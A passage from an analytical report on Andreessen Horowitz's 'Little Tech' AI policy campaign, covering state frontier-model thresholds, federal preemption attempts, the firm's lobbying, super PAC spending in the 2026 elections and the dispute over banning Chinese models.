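| New York's RAISE Act, final version | Developers of frontier models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these would apply to a startup with $10 million in revenue unless it also trained a very large model. That exception matters to a16z because an AI company can raise and spend large sums before it sells anything. Appenzeller said that some startups had spent $100 million on training within their first 12 months. SB 1047 could have covered such a company, and so could the first version of the RAISE Act. SB 53 requires less, mainly a public report with each new frontier model and prompt notice of serious incidents.

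### Which threshold?

Appenzeller calls any limit on computing power "a time bomb", because AI chips have become about 1,000 times faster in ten years. An Nvidia H100 chip, at his figure of four quadrillion operations a second, would need almost 800 years to reach California's limit of 10²⁶ operations. A chip 1,000 times faster would need less than ten months. A limit that now applies only to the owners of huge data centres could therefore apply to a small laboratory within a decade or so. But Appenzeller's own example was a limit of 10²³, which is 1,000 times lower than California's and makes the problem look nearer than it is.

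Legislators can update a threshold when it becomes outdated, and SB 53 requires a state agency to review its definitions every year. Perault doubts that lawmaking can keep up. He also objects to the threshold's aim, because he wants startups to compete at the frontier, where even an up-to-date threshold would apply to them.

Training costs are also hard to count. Many startups fine-tune a published model, which means training it further for a particular field such as legal work. The startup knows what it spent but often cannot find out what the original developer spent, and the law may not make clear whether the startup has to include that sum. Two companies that had each spent $55 million could cross a $100 million threshold by merging. Appenzeller expects large companies to exploit such rules by paying someone abroad to do part of the training.

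He and Perault therefore prefer a limit based on revenue. A company with half a billion dollars in sales usually has lawyers and accountants already, and inflation erodes a dollar limit far more slowly than progress in chips erodes a computing limit. They still see a problem with SB 53 putting a company that reached $500 million in annualized sales after about 15 months, with fewer than 100 employees, in the same class as Google. Perault himself thought it fair to reply that a company with such sales can afford a lawyer. The company would also be in that class only if it had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and many fast-growing AI companies sell products that run on other companies' models.

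Revenue has a different weakness, because it measures whether a company can pay for compliance, not what its model can do. A laboratory with billions from investors and no customers could build the most dangerous model in the world and still fall below a revenue threshold. California sensibly combines the two measures, using computing power to identify the models and revenue to decide who bears the heavier duties. Appenzeller would not accept the computing-power test. He argues that a small specialized model may be as risky as a large one, and that models only repeat what is already on the internet. The first point is reasonable, but the second is no longer true of the models of late 2026.

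### What the exemptions leave unsettled

California and New York have both adopted the kind of threshold that a16z preferred, yet the firm still opposes laws like theirs. In the spring 2026 podcast, Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said that SB 53-style safety reports favour whoever has the most lawyers, and Perault said the firm would strongly oppose them. Small companies are mostly exempt, so direct costs to them cannot explain this opposition. Part of the disagreement is about indirect costs to startups.

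Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are the clearest case. A developer cannot recall such a model or monitor its use, so a law that holds the developer liable for later misuse gives it a reason not to publish. Startups would then lose free models to build on, even if the law exempted all startups. Appenzeller says that fear of liability has already slowed American releases, and that some licences now exclude Europe. This is a good argument against broad liability for developers, but a weaker one against SB 53, which mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

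Startups that pay to use a large company's model face a similar but smaller problem. A $1 million cost is too small to change what a company with $100 billion in revenue charges, but delaying a model's release could hold up every product that depends on that model. Fine-tuning also creates legal uncertainty, because SB 53 counts the original training run together with later changes without making clear whether a startup must count a run that someone else paid for.

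The firm also worries that startups will face fifty different sets of state rules. Perault put the number of state AI bills at more than 1,000 in 2025 and about 1,500 in 2026, and thought roughly 200 had become law in 2025. One Tennessee bill, before its sponsors improved it, would have made it a felony of the same class as murder to use AI for work that requires a professional licence. A seven-person company cannot follow all of this legislation. But many of these bills, including the Tennessee one and those on chatbots, concern the use of AI, which a16z's roadmap would leave to the states. The roadmap would remove the state laws that large developers face but leave startups with much of the patchwork the firm complains about.

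In an April 2026 post, a16z also addressed how courts review state AI laws. The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress power over trade between states, and judges infer from it that a state may not burden that trade far more than the local benefit justifies. a16z argued that judges rarely have the data to weigh costs and benefits, so they may uphold laws that cripple startups and strike down useful ones that cost little to comply with. It asked legislators to give courts better evidence. This position is more careful than a demand for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, because it accepts that some state AI laws are worthwhile.

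### What Washington delivered

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and his officials soon adopted the founders' argument. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Vice President JD Vance suggested AI companies that asked for regulation might want to crush future competitors. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, spoke of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

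Preemption required an act of Congress, and the administration's allies failed to pass one. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Platformer's *How some Republicans changed their minds about AI safety* reported that even some Republicans grew nervous about the moratorium. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. McCune maintains that the moratorium was right and that people misunderstood it. But it would have blocked many state laws on the use of AI as well as on its development, so a16z was defending a measure that broke a16z's own rule. Republicans tried again in November 2025, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025), and failed again.

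Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order can lead to lawsuits and withhold some money, but it cannot repeal a state's law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this objection to every such move. When the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026 to declare that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules, Butler's group replied that the agency has no power to preempt them.

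The pressure may still have had some effect. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to consumers.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded in June with a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from that draft. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate users, protect minors and enforce general law.

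This is close to the division of powers in a16z's roadmap, but it comes with obligations the firm had not offered to accept. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers would face independent audits, risk plans and incident reports, with duties that depend on their size. Perault had named audits among the rules that burden startups most.

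Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. On 19 November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would replace weaker state rules and leave stronger ones in force. Any part of California's and New York's laws that went beyond the federal standard would survive, so a16z would not get the single national rule it wants. As of early December 2026 no federal statute preempts state AI laws, and Democrats take control of the House in January.

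### "Shutting down AI"

The most forceful federal action on AI came from the administration a16z's founders had endorsed. When Mike Masnick wrote in June 2026 that Trump was "shutting down AI", he meant mainly an order that reached Anthropic on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government used its export control powers to bar every foreign national from the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that this happened three days after launch.

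The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". MLex (2026) reported that the government had lifted the controls by 1 July, though it at first cleared Mythos 5 only for American organizations. The phrase "shutting down AI" exaggerates the suspension of two models for less than three weeks and, as Masnick adds, the limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Still, the intervention was stronger than anything in Biden's order.

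Masnick also quotes Dean Ball, who had worked in the White House on Trump's first AI plan. Earlier that month Trump had signed an order under which developers may submit new models for government tests up to 30 days before release. Ball argued that this voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". Techdirt supports its charge that the founders really wanted access by quoting an interview with the investor Jason Calacanis, who said Silicon Valley turned on Biden because he "didn't return their calls". But Calacanis does not work for a16z, and he said he was explaining other people's views.

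Masnick quotes no reply from the firm. He does reprint a possible defence from Horowitz's 2024 remarks, that governments should regulate AI once "things start happening that do need regulation". A model that helps people break into computer systems might qualify, but this would not justify the method, an unexplained order to one company. McCune and Perault had also addressed such a testing system in the spring, saying that they count it as licensing if a developer needs a government-approved test result before releasing a model, and that they are wary even of voluntary schemes that reward those who take part. According to Techdirt, some critics of Trump's testing scheme told reporters that its secret criteria leave small AI companies guessing and give larger ones an advantage, a complaint consistent with the firm's own platform.

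## Money, elections and the dispute over who speaks for startups, 2024 to 2026

Karpf had called "Little Tech" a cover for what investors want and expected the term not to last. It did last, and a16z's conduct since 2024 is better evidence on his charge than the wording of the platform. Much of that conduct fits either view of the firm, because an investor that cared only about its own returns would lobby for light rules on AI, and so would one that sincerely wanted startups to succeed. The revealing cases are those where small startups and the firm's large holdings have different interests.

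### What the firm owns

a16z is far larger than the companies it claims to speak for. It managed more than $100 billion at the end of April 2026, according to Andreessen Horowitz's *Who We Are*. In January it announced over $15 billion for a group of new funds, whereas all American venture firms together had raised $66.1 billion in the whole of 2025, according to Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026). A crypto fund of $2.2 billion followed in May, as reported by Weiss (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz’s crypto arm raises $2.2 billion for fifth venture fund*. In August the firm added $1.1 billion for AI hardware, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more*.

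These sums alone are weak evidence of whether the firm mainly backs small companies, since it can spread $15 billion over hundreds of them. The growth fund is more relevant, because it buys shares in companies that are already well established. George and Raghuram (2026) announced on 31 August, in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, that the fund had reached $8.5 billion. Their examples of companies that kept changing as they grew are the data company Databricks and SpaceX, both of which are large. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence on government, counts at least 142 AI companies in the firm's portfolio, including OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

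Andreessen Horowitz's *The Case for Scaling Venture* defends the firm's size. It argues that new technology companies routinely need hundreds of millions of dollars, so whoever fights for Little Tech must be ready to "arm David against a handful of Goliaths". The comparison fits a young AI company that takes on Google, but no longer fits OpenAI, which by 2026 was one of the companies that newer startups had to compete with.

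Andreessen has also kept his seat on the board of Meta. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* lists him as one of twelve candidates, and Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records that shareholders elected all twelve on 27 May. Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry enough votes to decide such elections alone, but *Meta AGM Results* calculated that Andreessen would have won 87 per cent without them. Andreessen co-wrote a platform against Big Tech, but as a director he has a legal duty to protect the interests of one of the largest Big Tech companies, which would gain if the government stopped blocking acquisitions.

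### Lobbying and access

The firm's federal lobbying grew quickly after Horowitz's December 2023 announcement. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* (Alamalhodaei, 2025). The 2025 figure is the Revolving Door Project's three-year total of $6.24 million minus the figures for 2023 and 2024.

| Period | a16z's federal lobbying |
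|---|---|
| 2023 | $950,000 |
| 2024 | $1.8 million |
| 2025 | About $3.5 million |
| January to March 2026 | $660,000 |

At that first-quarter pace, the firm would spend about $2.6 million on lobbying in 2026, less than the year before. That is still a large sum for a venture firm. In the first half of 2025, a16z narrowly outspent the venture industry's trade association. But Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon $4.4 million and Google $2.9 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI also spent more than a16z. On this measure, the founders were right that Big Tech has far more paid representation in Washington.

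Money is a poor measure of a16z's access to officials. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reported in February that the firm was regularly "the first outside call" for top White House officials and senior Republican aides in Congress when they considered a move that could affect AI companies. Current and former aides said they consult Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist. According to the Revolving Door Project, one former White House official told Bloomberg that McCune could veto any proposal on AI. This is probably an exaggeration, because in June Trump set up a voluntary testing scheme of a kind McCune had been suspicious of that spring.

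Several people from the firm have also worked in the government or advised it. Sriram Krishnan, a general partner at a16z for four years, advised the White House on AI until June 2026, and Scott Kupor, a managing partner for 16 years, runs the federal personnel office. Andreessen joined the president's council of science and technology advisers in March. In June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put him on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon on strategy and on which technologies to buy. *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the appointment is legal, but that his firm has invested billions in companies whose prospects depend on such decisions, and that his financial disclosure is not public. In its 2024 platform, the firm complained that military buyers favour incumbents. If Andreessen advises the Pentagon to buy from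 newer companies, he will help both startups in general and his own portfolio, so the appointment does not help decide between the two views.

### From Fairshake to Leading the Future

The firm's election money went mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. The first was Fairshake, which supports candidates friendly to crypto. The Revolving Door Project counts $47 million from a16z to Fairshake and its two affiliates for the 2024 elections, while Gazetteer SF puts the firm's gifts to Fairshake at $67 million. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator sceptical of crypto. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) writes that Fairshake builds up a huge reserve, punishes candidates who want stricter rules and rewards possible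 allies in both parties.

In August 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC network for AI modeled on Fairshake. The two groups shared a strategist, Josh Vlasto (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against stricter AI laws*). Vlasto led the new network with Zac Moffatt, who heads the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Like a16z, Leading the Future wants one national AI law in place of state laws.

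Andreessen and Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that they gave another $25 million between them early in 2026. Brockman and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each by April, according to Sludge's *AI super PACs are unleashing millions to tilt primaries in their favor* (2026).

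By May 2026 the firm and its founders had given $115.5 million to federal political committees for the 2026 elections, including $47.5 million to Fairshake and $12 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. The total is from a New York Times count reported in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. The Latin Times, citing the same count, put George Soros second with $102.9 million and Elon Musk third with $85 million. The country's largest disclosed donor has little in common with a startup of ten employees, though Big Tech had election money too. Meta alone set aside $65 million for state races, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

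The alliance with Brockman is a bigger problem for the founders than the size of the gifts, because it fits poorly with their theory that large AI developers want regulation. Anthropic behaved somewhat as the theory predicts. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI factions* that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safety rules, though Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Brockman, OpenAI's president, paid for the opposite campaign. a16z could reasonably accept help from anyone who shared its aims, but it also owned shares in OpenAI, which gains from weaker state safety laws whether or not any startup does.

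### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member and co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in a Manhattan district. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge, working from federal records, put the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher in the June primary.

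The result is weak evidence that the money worked, since Bores lost with nearly twice as much AI money supporting him as opposing him. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future kept one author of an AI law out of Congress without electing an opponent of such laws. It may still have gained if other legislators now expect a costly campaign against them for proposing AI rules.

The campaign against Bores fits the interests of a shareholder in OpenAI better than those of a typical startup. The final version of the RAISE Act, which Bores wrote, exempts nearly all startups but not OpenAI. His first version could have reached a few well-funded startups, and a16z could say that it feared many different state laws more than this one, but a campaign for small companies would still have had better targets.

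### The November results

Tallies of AI groups' spending on the 2026 elections differ. Stan reported that Tech Influence Watch, run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using a tracker by the publication Transformer, gives $72.3 million. Of that total, Leading the Future's side, which a16z funded, spent $27.9 million, and groups that want stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

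Leading the Future avoided most close races in the autumn, spending about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It backed Republicans in the three competitive races that Gage lists and lost all of them. The most expensive was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham according to press reports, or $3.2 million in the federal records that Transformer had counted by 6 November. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

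Most of Fairshake's wins came in races where its candidates were already favourites. A spokesman said that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Fairshake had claimed credit for Sherrod Brown's defeat in Ohio in 2024. The crypto and AI industries spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won.

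The money's effect is hard to judge because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day. Public First backed candidates in both parties, and the Democrats it backed won while the Republicans mostly lost, so party seems to have mattered more than AI money. But AI may also have contributed to the Democrats' gains. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A Republican whose main outside supporter was an AI super PAC could have been hurt by both their party and their link to AI.

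Leading the Future calls its work "a multi-cycle effort" and says 2028 will be the real test. This is an excuse, but it is also a plausible plan because the group still has just over $20 million. Sam Altman, whose company's president is among the group's largest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Others who took up the name

By 2025 others besides a16z were using the term "Little Tech". On 2 April the firm launched a lobbying group, the American Innovators Network, with three AI and technology companies and Y Combinator, an investor that puts small sums into very young startups and trains their founders. McCune said at the launch that startups had for too long been "shut out of the rooms where innovation policy gets made". Axios reported that the group's director, Vanessa Day, came from Targeted Victory, the consulting firm whose head would soon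 help run Leading the Future.

Y Combinator used the name for quite different ends on the same day. Speakers at its "Little Tech Competition Summit" in Washington included Lina Khan; Andrew Ferguson, her successor at the Federal Trade Commission; and Teresa Ribera of the European Commission, according to Gazetteer SF. Officials like these enforce the antitrust rules that the 2024 platform had complained about. Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Trump, praised Khan's work. A day earlier, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, had told senators that Apple's "monopolistic control" kept its customers from using the best AI, citing the voice assistant Siri.

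The summit counts against the idea that the term "Little Tech" is only a disguise for a16z's interests, since people with other aims found it useful. It also undermines a16z's claim to speak for startups, because a group with at least as good a claim to represent very young companies wanted more enforcement against Big Tech. Karpf granted that Tan sincerely believes in helping founders, but thought both investors wanted above all to preserve profitable ways to exit their investments.

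In 2026, two groups with a16z's money or name behind them took opposite sides on Illinois's SB 315, a bill similar to the RAISE Act. Build American AI, an affiliate of Leading the Future, supported it, while the American Innovators Network criticized it. The Revolving Door Project quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who suspected that a16z was trying "to hedge its bets". A simpler explanation is that the groups have different partners, OpenAI's president in one and startups in the other, and a large developer and small companies could disagree about the bill.

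### Competition and the firm's portfolio

The length of a venture fund is a better defence for a16z than its choice of allies. Venture funds commonly last ten years or more, and some of the companies a16z will back with the money it raised in 2026 do not exist yet. If incumbents can shut newcomers out of the market, those investments will fail. The firm therefore has a selfish reason to want markets to stay open, and it shares young founders' interests on many questions, such as exemptions for small companies and free access to open-weight models.

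But the argument applies only to the part of a16z's business that looks for new companies. Once a portfolio company leads its market, a16z earns more if new rivals stay out. It can also profit from selling startups to Google. The argument explains why a16z would oppose a costly licence for every AI developer, but not why it would campaign against rules that apply only to the largest developers.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, raises a different objection in its survey *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026). The survey describes 18 of the firm's investments, including gambling platforms, AI companions and a site that hosts models for making sexual deepfakes. One company, Doublespeed, received $1 million from an a16z programme in 2025. It runs thousands of fake social media accounts on real phones so that AI-generated advertisements appear to come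 from ordinary people. Its founder said that some advertisements for dietary supplements should "be like kind of illegal".

Johnston's survey of 18 companies weakens the platform's assumption that whatever helps startups also helps the country. It also complicates the firm's preference for rules on the use of AI, because those are the rules that would threaten a company like Doublespeed. Johnston chose the companies for their notoriety and acknowledges that they do not represent the whole portfolio, so the survey cannot show how a16z usually invests. It also does not show that "Little Tech" is a cover for large companies, since several of the businesses it describes are small.

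### The dispute over Chinese models

In January 2025, Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association denied that Big Tech and Little Tech were really divided. In July 2026, startups and the largest AI laboratories clashed over Chinese models. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, reports suggested that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models. Nearly 200 American startups objected in letters from a new group, the Little Tech Association, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton were among the signatories.

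Many startups build on Chinese models because they are cheap and capable. Without them, according to the letters, startups would have to buy access from Anthropic or OpenAI, the two companies that had pushed hardest for restrictions. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". Anthropic and OpenAI cited security concerns, and a White House official alleged that Moonshot had trained its model partly on the output of Anthropic's Fable. The association asked for narrow restrictions that addressed real security problems.

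This makes Shapiro's denial look too sweeping, though he had allowed for narrow exceptions. The two laboratories reportedly stood almost alone in the industry, so the dispute was closer to Andreessen's story of the Baptists and Bootleggers than to a fight between all of Big Tech and all startups.

The possible ban also created a direct conflict among a16z's interests, because it would have raised costs for many of the startups the firm invests in and reduced competition for OpenAI, in which it holds shares. Andreessen's 2023 plan does not show which side the firm would take, because its aims for open source AI and for China conflict. The firm appears to have taken no public position, and The Next Web does not name it among the signatories. Open opposition to a ban would have been good evidence that a16z puts startups first even when that could hurt one of its largest companies. Its apparent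 silence is weaker evidence for the critics, because the firm could have argued against a ban in private, and the White House said it had never seriously discussed a blanket ban.
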